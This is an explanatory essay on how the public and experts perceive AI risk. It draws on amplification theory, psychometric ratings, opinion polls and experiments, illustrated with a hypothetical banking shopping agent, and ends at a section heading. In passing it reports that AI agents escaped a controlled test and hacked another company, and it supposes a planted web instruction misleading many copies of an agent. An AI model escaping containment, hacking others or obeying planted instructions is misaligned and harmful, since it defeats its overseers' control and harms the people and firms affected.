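Death tolls also leave out what an accident reveals about the system that caused it. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, take the term "signal value" from Slovic's work to describe what an event suggests about future dangers. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people know how railways fail. A small accident in a nuclear reactor can cause much more alarm if people think it means that the managers do not understand the system and that worse may follow.

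This reaction can be rational. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new shopping agent empties a customer's account either once in a million purchases or once in a thousand, and that a careful observer puts the chance of the worse rate at 10%. If one of the first 1,000 purchases then empties an account, the observer should become almost 99% sure of the worse rate, because the chance of at least one such failure was 63% at the worse rate and only 0.1% at the better rate. This holds even if the bank refunds the money the same day. One more train crash would change the estimate of risk for railways far less, because they already have a long record.

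But the result depends on how the observer heard about the failure. If the agent has made a billion purchases, it will have emptied about 1,000 accounts even at the better rate, and a journalist who looks for a victim will find one. Even if the story is true, it provides almost no evidence about the rate.

### How a signal grows or fades

Kasperson and colleagues proposed a framework for how such a signal changes as it spreads. In their terms, scientists, companies, agencies, news media, campaigners and friends act as "stations", which pass on some parts of a message and drop others. They suggest that fear tends to grow when coverage is heavy, when experts dispute the facts in public, or when the story is dramatic or evokes a strong image, such as a mushroom cloud. People then respond, for example by protesting or boycotting a product, and their response has further effects.

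Their main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. It may also have increased the physical danger, because nuclear plants around the world shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, and those are the riskiest stages of operation. Public reaction can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers, including French ones, fell by over 25%.

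The same process can make people too calm. Kasperson and colleagues list indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and aflatoxins (carcinogens from mould) in peanut butter as serious hazards that attracted relatively little public interest.

Newspapers are one likely influence on how many deaths people attribute to different causes. Slovic and colleagues report that two US newspapers on opposite coasts ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Lay estimates of deaths from each cause followed this coverage more closely than the true figures would explain. The correlation cannot show that newspapers caused the errors, because editors may also print what readers already care about.

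Public worry can influence experts, too. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide at a time of intense concern about chemicals in food and water. It concentrated on exposure through food and water, although it knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people. Anyone who treated the public's concern and the agency's focus as independent warnings about food would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

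Kasperson and colleagues called the framework "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which risks cause a public outcry. It also has a conceptual problem, because a reaction can only be called amplified relative to some baseline. They deny that there is a "true" risk that society distorts, but in their examples the baseline usually comes from technical experts. If those experts have underestimated a danger, a reaction that looks amplified may be about right. Kasperson and colleagues partly allow for this by describing amplification as a way for society to correct assessments that are too narrow. A large outcry after a small accident is therefore not enough by itself to show that anyone has overreacted.

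### Ratings of AI

Thirty hazards are too few to show whether two factors underlie most risk judgements. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. Their data set, the Basel Risk Norms, covers overall riskiness and nine scales much like those used in 1978. Two factors again accounted for almost 80% of the variation in the nine scales, but most of that came from the first, which resembles dread. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. Ratings of how new a risk is, and of how well the people exposed to it understand it, were related to the first factor at least as closely as to the second. The two-factor structure found in early studies may partly reflect which hazards the researchers chose.

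Together, the nine scales still predicted 81.8% of the variation in average riskiness ratings for hazards that the statistical model had not yet seen. Hussain and colleagues then predicted the ratings without the scales, using data on which words people think of when they hear another word. This worked almost as well, at 74.9%, and the two methods together reached 91%. Word associations can come from films and headlines as well as from real experience of danger, so a hazard's average rating may partly measure its reputation.

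"Artificial intelligence" is also a very broad thing to rate. One person may picture a chess program and another an agent with access to a bank account. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, avoided some of this vagueness by asking a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany about 71 short statements on what AI might do in the next ten years, such as raise living standards or see humans as a threat. Each person judged a random 15 of these on six-point scales, which covered personal risk, usefulness, how likely the statement was to come true, and how positive or negative it seemed. Across the 71 statements, the averages followed the pattern

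overall value ≈ 0.710 × perceived benefit − 0.504 × perceived risk,

where each quantity counts in standard deviations from its average. A use of AI that scored one standard deviation above average on both benefit and risk would come out at about 0.2 above average in overall value. How likely people thought a statement was to come true made no significant difference.

The larger weight on benefit suggests that some unease about agents may reflect doubt about whether they are useful. A customer who enjoys choosing a coat gains little from an agent that does it for her, so she may not accept even a small risk. But "useful" and "positive" are close in meaning, and people rated both in the same questionnaire, so the similar wording may explain part of the strong link. The study also cannot show whether people weigh benefits first or call a technology useful because they already like it.

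### What averages hide

Risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in value in the German study. This figure describes averages rather than individuals, so it does not show that almost nothing else mattered to each person. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg long criticised the psychometric paradigm for using averages in this way.

Suppose that half of the variation in each person's ratings of dread and of risk is common to everyone, and half is peculiar to that person. Suppose also that the common half is the same for dread and risk, and that the personal halves are unrelated. The correlation between individual ratings of dread and risk is then .5, so dread explains 25% of the variation in risk. If researchers average the ratings of 100 people, the personal parts nearly cancel out. The correlation rises to .99, and dread seems to explain 98% of the variation, although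 no individual's ratings have changed.

Brauner and colleagues had about 230 ratings for each statement, enough for most such differences to disappear in the average. Averages are still the right thing to study when asking why the public as a whole worries more about one use of AI than another. But they are a poor guide to why one customer worries and her neighbour does not, which the bank needs to know before deciding how to answer them.

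*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examined US survey data on Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines for each disease. Catastrophic impact, fatal consequences and dread went together for all four, and lack of knowledge among the public went with lack of knowledge among scientists. But lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for two of the four. The study analysed each risk separately, so its factors describe how people differ in their views of a single risk. The 1978 factors describe how hazards differ from one another, so both results can be right. Most people may see reactors and aircraft as both uncontrollable and catastrophic, while the people who feel least able to avoid Covid-19 need not be the ones who expect it to kill the most.

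This third factor could matter a great deal for AI agents, because their owners hand over much of the control. A researcher who combined answers about control with answers about dread could not tell whether customers wanted a stop button or feared a disaster.

### Which scales describe facts about AI agents?

Most of the nine scales concern something an outsider could check. The table applies them to the shopping agent, replacing death with loss of money.

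| Scale | What someone could check |
|---|---|
| Newness | How long customers have used this version, with these powers |
| Scientific knowledge | Whether independent testers can estimate how often it fails, and how far their estimates differ |
| Knowledge among those exposed | Whether customers can say correctly what it has access to and who pays for its mistakes |
| Control | Whether the owner can stop it, limit its spending or reverse a purchase in time |
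| Voluntariness | Whether a customer can refuse it and still use the bank normally |
| Delay | How long a mistake usually takes to come to light |
| Catastrophic potential | How many accounts a single fault or attack could reach |
| Severity | How much one customer could lose in a single mishap |
| Dread | Only how the customer feels |

New systems sometimes fail more often than established ones. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, and that engineers typically did not calculate the chance of failure in advance. An AI agent can also become new again when the company replaces the model that runs it, since the old version's record may not apply to the new one. People are therefore right to treat newness as a reason for caution, though they can't judge from that alone how large the risk is.

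Gaps in scientific knowledge are even more clearly a matter of fact. For example, two competent teams might test the same agent and reach estimates of its failure rate that differ a hundredfold.

Ratings of control need more careful interpretation, because people can misjudge how much control they have. Most drivers, for example, believe they are better than average. An owner who approves every purchase her AI agent makes may feel safe even if she clicks "yes" without reading. Another may feel helpless because she has never found the spending limit. Both owners' ratings would be honest but inaccurate.

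Catastrophic potential can matter even when an agent is only buying a coat. A million customers may use the same agent, and an instruction planted on one popular website could mislead many copies of it on the same afternoon. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause disables several systems that were supposed to be independent. A customer who worries that everyone could lose money at once may have noticed a danger that an average error rate per purchase would not reveal.

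People may answer even factual rating scales from a general impression. Someone who dislikes banks may rate a bank's AI agent as new, uncontrollable and poorly understood without knowing anything about it. Researchers can test for this by changing one feature at a time. If the bank adds a working stop button and tells customers about it, ratings of control should improve while ratings of newness stay the same. If all the ratings improve, or none do, people are probably reporting an overall feeling.

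A rating of dread can't be right or wrong, though dread can be a reasonable response to the other eight qualities. Fear is also unpleasant, so a bank has some reason to care about it even if the agent is safe. But dread alone gives an engineer nothing to investigate. The bank would learn more by asking its customers and engineers the other eight questions separately and comparing their answers. For example, if customers say they can't stop the agent, a better explanation may be enough when the engineers can show them how, but the customers are right if the engineers can't stop it either.

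## Surveys of the public and of experts

The questions in national polls are broader than these, and are usually about AI as a whole. The polls can still show how common unease is, what people say they fear, and whether experts share those fears.

### What people say they fear

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans who use AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents that harm it. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none.

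The 33% is the share of Americans who worry about autonomy more than about misuse. It excludes people who worry about both but worry at least as much about misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Neither question covers the smaller harms a shopping agent could cause.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. But respondents could call every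 goal important without having to choose between them. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, and most gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy.

Questions that mention a trade-off are more informative. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

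People can use AI and still be uneasy about it. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI firms, yet half of Britons use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) reports a similar split in an October poll of 2,545 adults, in which 57% thought AI was bad for society but 50% thought it was good for them personally.

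### How the wording changes the result

Two Ipsos polls taken about three weeks apart gave different results, probably in large part because they offered different answer options. In September, 39% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample thought AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% thought the impact was positive, and half were unsure or gave no answer. In October, almost everyone in the ABC News poll chose a side, with 57% saying AI was bad for society and 42% saying it was good. If the samples are comparable, the people without a view in September leaned towards "good", by about 31 points to 18. Strong opinions leaned towards "bad", with 17% of the October sample calling AI "extremely" bad for society and only 2% calling it "extremely" good.

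Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys and found more negative than positive answers about AI in all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one pollster's wording. In the Pew Research Center's June survey of 3,488 adults, for example, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Roser included only surveys with random samples, because panels that anyone can join sometimes give absurd results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel.

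Answers about human extinction vary even more. In the US, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival, but only 33% in the ABC News poll saw a "high risk" of extinction. Roy Morgan (2025) asked Australians a yes-or-no question about whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and 25% said yes, up from 20% in 2023. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* describes an earlier survey in which about one in three Australians thought extinction from AI within 50 years was at least moderately likely.

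Roser takes the 73% as the share who believe AI could threaten humanity's survival, which is fair if "could" includes small chances. But concern about extinction may reflect how bad it would be more than how likely it seems, just as a parent can be very concerned about meningitis without expecting a child to catch it. An expert who says extinction is improbable does not contradict people who are concerned for this reason.

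### How little opinion moved in 2026

The 39% who saw a negative impact in September was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, and up from 36% in August. But the September poll had a margin of error of three points in either direction. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points,

so a three-point rise could easily have occurred by chance. Quinnipiac's figures barely moved over six months. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, and the share who expected more good was 34% both times.

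In those months, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and major AI companies called for a slowdown. Most of Lange's respondents (69%) had followed the news about the slowdown.

Public opinion may have stayed steady because general unease about AI hardly responds to the hazard, which would make it weak evidence. But steady opinion can also be reasonable, since someone who already expected AI agents to break out of tests learns little when one does. The survey questions were also broad. A person can become much more afraid of agents and still expect AI to do more good than harm in daily life, because most of that good doesn't come from agents. To find out whether unease follows the hazard, a pollster would have to ask about agents specifically, before and after an incident.

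Averages can also hide changes within groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups live with the same AI systems, so the hazard alone cannot explain why only liberals became more concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar split, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. If people's worry depends partly on their political affiliation, it is weaker evidence of danger. However, Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to the narrower issue of human control.

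Pew's longer series is even harder to connect with agents. Concern outweighed excitement for about four in ten Americans in 2021 and 2022, and for roughly half in 2023. It has hardly changed since, at 51% in 2024 and 52% in June 2026. Nearly all of the rise therefore came soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, well before most people could have handed an agent their card. Excitement has kept falling, from 11% in 2024 to 9% in 2026. (The 2021 question also had slightly different wording.)

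Some of the shift in public opinion in September 2026 may have been a response to experts' warnings. YouGov surveyed Britons after a week of public warnings about AI and published the results as *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. If the warnings caused the worry, then the worry adds little evidence beyond the warnings themselves.

### Experts and the public on the same questions

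The largest direct comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In summer and autumn 2024, Pew asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions.

| Share who... | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| are highly concerned that AI will eliminate jobs | 56% | 25% |
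| are highly concerned about a loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| are highly concerned that people will get inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| are highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| have little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| have little or no confidence that the US government will regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| expect AI to benefit them personally more than harm them | 24% | 76% |

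The experts were far more optimistic overall, but they shared several of the public's specific worries. In both groups, more people feared that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate too much. Seventy percent of the experts also worried about inaccurate information, which suggests that the public's worry about it doesn't come only from misunderstanding AI.

The groups differed most on jobs, and the last row of the table suggests a reason. People who build or study AI may benefit from it, so an expert can be calm and a truck driver worried, and both can be right about their own prospects. The public's worry about work has continued since the survey. In June 2026, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put jobs in their household at risk, according to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*.

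### Disagreements about likelihood and about value

Pew's questions mix how likely people think something is with how much they would mind it. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked about the two separately in *Perception gaps in risk, benefit, and value between experts and public* (2025). They gave 119 academic AI experts the same 71 statements that 1,100 people in Germany had rated, and published the comparison in *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). The table shows average ratings for four of the statements on a scale from −100 to +100. "Value" means how positive or negative people would find the development if it came true.

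| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Value: public | Value: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 | −46 | −51 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | −43 | −81 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 | +57 | −34 | +3 |
| divides society | +42 | +44 | −40 | −78 |

Both groups thought loss of control would be bad, but the public leaned towards expecting it and the experts did not. This is a disagreement about facts, so better information could in principle narrow it. The experts thought it slightly more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, but on average they rated this as neither good nor bad. An information campaign about the labour market would not resolve this difference, because the public already shares the experts' expectation but dislikes the outcome more. The experts were more pessimistic than the public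 about social division.

When judging overall value, the experts gave benefit about three times as much weight as risk, while the public gave benefit about twice as much. Brauner and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may make experts less sensitive to risk. Experts may also be more willing to accept risks from a technology that has benefited them.

The public's average rating for AI destroying humanity was only −43, which is strange because people were supposed to assume that it had happened and say how positive or negative that would be. Some participants presumably answered carelessly or didn't take the statement seriously. Half of all participants finished within 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds for each of 75 ratings. Random answers average out at zero, so they pull a group's scores towards the middle. This may partly explain why the public seemed to find the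 destruction of humanity so much more likely than the experts did. It would also make the public's views look less varied than the experts', which Brauner and colleagues read as a sign of more nuanced expert judgement. But random answers cannot easily explain the +18 for loss of control, because they would not push an average past zero.

The expert averages are also unreliable because each person rated only 15 statements. A typical statement had about 25 expert ratings, so its average could be off by roughly 25 points in either direction. The 42-point gap on loss of control exceeds that margin, but the 11-point gap on the likelihood of job losses falls within it.

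### Where "4,000 times" comes from

In a survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, writes that expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher than that, and AI experts put it 30,000 times higher.

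Noetel's article contains enough figures to reconstruct roughly what the lower number means. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times as many is 600,000 a year, which fits Noetel's picture of five Dreamliners crashing every day. Over the 75 years to 2100, that adds up to 45 million deaths. The lowest forecast in the article is a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. To match 45 million expected deaths, such a catastrophe would have to kill about 2.25 billion people on average:

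(0.02 × 2.25 billion deaths) ÷ 75 years = 600,000 deaths a year = 4,000 × 150.

The aviation figure is a count of deaths, whereas the AI figure multiplies a forecast by an assumed death toll and spreads the result evenly over 75 years. The forecast covers the rest of the century, although Noetel calls the result the level of risk that Australians "currently face". The 2% estimate also means that such a catastrophe very probably won't happen. The ratio compares total deaths, and comparing deaths per flight with deaths per AI request would give a different answer. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), a notice on another of the university's websites, repeats the 4,000 and 30,000 figures without the forecasts.

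Even so, the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. If the forecast were a hundred times too high, the ratio would still be 40. For AI to match aviation on this measure, the chance of a catastrophe on that scale by 2100 would have to be about one in 200,000. People who want aviation-grade safety are asking for that standard, and it is hard to see how any AI company could demonstrate today that it meets it.

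The 94% is a weaker finding than it looks, because respondents give up nothing by asking for high standards in a survey, and many may not have known how safe flying is. Noetel also reports answers to questions that stated a trade-off. Eight in ten Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. Because these questions supplied the probabilities, the answers reflect what people value more than what they know. However, a hypothetical delay is much easier to accept than a real one.

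Noetel argues that a lack of trust holds back the use of AI more than ignorance does. When asked what stops people using it, 57% chose privacy and 32% chose distrust of the companies, and lack of knowledge was not the top barrier. But people can't report a gap in their knowledge that they haven't noticed. In Noetel's survey, 83% thought regulation lagged behind the technology. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) surveyed a separate sample of 2,010 Australians and found that only 9% had heard of the country's AI Safety Institute or its National AI Plan. The 83% may well be right, but few of them can have formed that view by examining what the government was doing.

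### Which experts, and how far they agree

How "experts" answer depends heavily on who is in the sample. In the Pew survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private firms. Of the 119 people counted as experts in the German study, 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI and another 51 called themselves well informed, so fewer than half claimed to be experts. Brauner and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and publicly listed addresses, and asked them to forward the invitation.

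Older fields have similar divisions. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found that toxicologists in industry, universities and government judged chemical risks differently. They were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on people, so members of the public who doubted those predictions agreed with many toxicologists.

Estimates vary most for catastrophic risk. Noetel cites estimates of 2% to 12% by 2100 from forecasters, and 2% to 25% from AI researchers and the heads of AI companies. In September 2026 the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to Lange. Averaging these numbers would not establish the actual risk, because the people who gave them use different definitions and dates, and none of them has been able to check their predictions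 against earlier catastrophes of this kind.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) criticises a 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. It argues that asking for such probabilities is the wrong approach because it treats people who build AI as if they could foresee its effects. The paper's own survey reached 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked an open question about the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and 4% named problems of alignment and control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%).

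O'Donovan and colleagues use the 3% to argue that extinction gets too much attention. The figure shows that most AI researchers were more concerned about other things, but a researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity may still worry more about fake news, which is already here. The 3% therefore doesn't contradict the estimates that O'Donovan and colleagues criticise. It also isn't comparable with Quinnipiac's 73%, which came from a direct question about survival. If Quinnipiac had asked Americans for their single greatest worry about AI, many would probably have said jobs.

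The survey also supports Pew's finding that experts and the public share many fears. The researchers and a sample of the British public picked the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. An expert who wants to reassure the public may do better to explain AI's benefits than to insist that the harms are small, which many experts don't believe.

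Fewer than one in 12 of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited took part, and those who answered may not resemble those who did not. Their survey and Pew's both date from 2024, before AI agents were in wide use and before leading AI companies called for a slowdown, so experts may be more worried now.

### Are experts' judgements different, and are they better?

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine existing studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately, though researchers had long believed that the two groups differ. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic traits linked to how people rate risk, so expertise may not have caused any difference in their ratings.

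The Pew survey is large enough to show that AI experts and the public give different answers, but Rowe and Wright's objection still applies to why they differ. Most of Pew's experts were men, and men were more enthusiastic about AI in both groups. Among the experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned. If half of the experts had been women, their overall figure would have been about 42% instead of 47%, and the gap with the public would have shrunk from 36 points to about 31. So gender explains a small part of the difference. Income, education, and the fact that people who dislike AI seldom choose to work in it may explain more.

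Accuracy is harder to test because researchers need to know the right answers. According to *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002), only one earlier study had tested how accurately experts and lay people judge the size of risks, and it relied on 15 experts of mixed backgrounds. Wright and colleagues tested underwriters, who price risks for insurers, and university students. Both groups had trouble putting their estimates on the right scale but were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood. Wright and colleagues questioned the assumption that expert risk assessors judge the size of risks better than lay people.

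Neither group's fears about AI can be fully tested this way yet. But the German statements have a ten-year deadline, so anyone will be able to check some of them by the mid-2030s. If AI has destroyed many jobs by then, both the public and the experts will have been right. If humans still control AI, the experts will seem to have judged better than the public, though a good track record is weaker evidence when the question is about a rare disaster.

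## Experiments on what alarms people and what reassures them

Surveys cannot easily show what causes a worry. Someone who thinks of AI agents as autonomous may also think of them as new, clever and owned by companies they dislike, and any of these could be the cause. Experimenters can separate these features by giving randomly assigned groups descriptions that differ in only one feature. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, that feature made the difference. The same method can test whether a warning or an explanation changes people's minds.

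### Describing an AI as autonomous

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 2,702 US adults read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant that does calculations and looks things up. In one version, an autonomous Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, switched from maths to reading about wind and heat, and kept reading for a long time. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation. Other versions varied whether Corion was sentient (able to sense and feel). The sentient Corion took intense pleasure in the breeze, while the non-sentient one felt nothing.

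Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people". They also rated their support for banning some advanced kinds of AI. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings typically vary between people. The figures for experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from other statistics.

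| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy: perceived harm | Sentience: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | not varied | no clear effect | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | +0.32 | not varied | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

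Autonomy increased perceived harm every time, but not by much. If we picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the autonomous version would give the higher harm rating about 58% of the time in experiment 1 and about 53% of the time in experiment 4, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect was small even though readers saw a large difference in Corion's own autonomy, which they rated in experiment 1 at an average of 75 out of 100 for the autonomous version and 12 for the other. This may be because the harm questions were about robots and AIs in general, so a reader could find Corion alarming without changing their view of other AI.

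Sentience seemed just as alarming in experiment 2, but the text did not mention autonomy, and readers inferred it. They rated the sentient Corion about 37 points more autonomous than the non-sentient one. When experiments 3 and 4 stated separately whether Corion was autonomous, sentience no longer increased perceived harm. People may therefore have been reacting more to the autonomy they inferred than to sentience. Pauketat and colleagues also consider whether the results differed because news about AI had changed by experiment 3, which they ran after the release of ChatGPT.

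The experiments found no effect on support for bans, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. People who saw more harm in AI also tended to support bans, with correlations between .45 and .58. Even if perceived harm caused all of that link, the small increases in perceived harm in these experiments would raise support for bans by only about 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations, too little to detect reliably. The questions also concerned things like a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", which someone who wants a spending limit on shopping agents has no particular reason to support. In earlier research that Pauketat and colleagues cite, people who read that a robot was autonomous became more supportive of halting robotics research.

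It is reasonable to worry about autonomy, because if an agent pays without asking, nobody can catch a mistake until the money has gone. But Corion also chose its own goals, whereas a shopping agent that abandoned a purchase to pursue its own interests would be malfunctioning. The experiments cannot show whether readers disliked the lack of approval, the self-chosen goals or both. Sentience is a much poorer guide to this kind of danger, since an agent could lose a customer's money whether or not it felt anything.

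### Mistakes that few people would make

People also judge an AI by which tasks it gets wrong. This is a sensible way to judge a person. Suppose strong pupils fail an easy maths problem 1% of the time and weak pupils fail it 20% of the time. A wrong answer then raises the odds that a pupil is weak 20-fold. If strong pupils fail a hard problem 40% of the time and weak pupils fail it 80% of the time, a wrong answer only doubles the odds.

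In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people reason about AI in the same way, and whether they should. They gave 414 school maths problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, from those nearly everyone could solve to those hardly anyone could.

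Another 911 people then earned small bonuses for predicting ChatGPT's results. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when the true figure was close to 80% for both. Dreyfuss and Raux call this "human projection" and describe it with a formula:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI,

where λ is 0 for someone who does not project at all and 1 for someone who assumes that AI finds hard exactly what people find hard.

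Participants also saw ChatGPT attempt one problem and then revised their prediction for another. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that a failure on an easy problem lowered expectations about five percentage points more than a failure on a hard one, and that a success on a hard problem raised them about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. In this experiment, projection led to false comfort at least as readily as to false alarm. A customer who has watched an agent plan a complicated trip may be too confident that it can order a coat in the right size.

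In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions, had answered the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where in the car to install one is a reasonable mistake, while advice on baby food is a strange one. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, but participants' estimates of Dewey's performance fell 80% more after strange mistakes than after reasonable ones. When participants were offered a link to either Dewey or some parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones.

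Dreyfuss and Raux consider this reaction excessive, because most of Dewey's answers were very useful. They are right if all that matters is how often Dewey makes mistakes. But the danger also depends on whether anyone notices them, so the chatbot mistakes that alarm people most can be the least dangerous. A parent who asks about car seats will ignore advice on baby food, but may follow plausible but wrong advice on car seats.

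A strange mistake by an agent with a credit card may cost money before anyone sees it. The agent's owner might reasonably let it work alone on tasks it does well and check the rest, but she can't tell which tasks it does well if its failures don't follow a pattern she recognises. So although a strange mistake is weak evidence that the agent fails often, it is a good reason to keep requiring her approval for purchases.

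### Human-like wording and manner

Many critics of AI coverage object to language that makes software sound like a person. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language affects readers' opinions in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 718 Americans articles about the models behind chatbots or about recommendation systems, with or without human-like wording. The human-like version of the chatbot article stated that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version stated that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

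The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be with and without an effect. When they combined the results for the two kinds of AI, the data favoured no meaningful effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including fears about loss of control. The study covered a single reading session, so repeated exposure could still matter. Both versions also conveyed the same unsettling fact, and readers may have responded to that.

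How an AI behaves towards its user may matter more than how an article describes it. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a problem to an AI or a person, and saw each result. The AI was better at the hard problems and people were better at the easy ones, with 78% correct against the AI's 66%. Participants then decided who should do the remaining problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% gave it all of them, including the easy ones. When the experimenters presented it as a "black box", only 15% did. The difference is about 11 people, so its exact size is uncertain.

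Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied an AI financial adviser with 1,256 participants. Among people who knew little about finance, those who found the adviser more human-like trusted its competence more and so saw less risk in following its advice. The opposite held for people who knew a lot about finance, who saw more risk when they found the adviser more human-like. These results are partly correlational, because people shown the same design differed in how human they found it, and trusting people may simply find an adviser more human. But if the pattern is causal, a human-like manner reassures the people least able to tell whether the advice is good. A bank that adds a name and a typing effect to calm its customers does not make the agent any less likely to lose their money.

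### What warnings of catastrophe do

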